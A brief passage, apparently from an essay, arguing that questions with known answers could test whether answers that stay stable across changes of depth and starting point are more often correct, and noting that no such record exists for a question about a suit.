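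Questions with known answers would still be useful for testing whether stable answers are more often right. If answers that stayed the same through every change of depth and starting point were right 95% of the time, and the others only 60%, stability would be some evidence that an answer to a similar factual question was right, even if nobody could yet check it. There would be no such record for the question about the suit.
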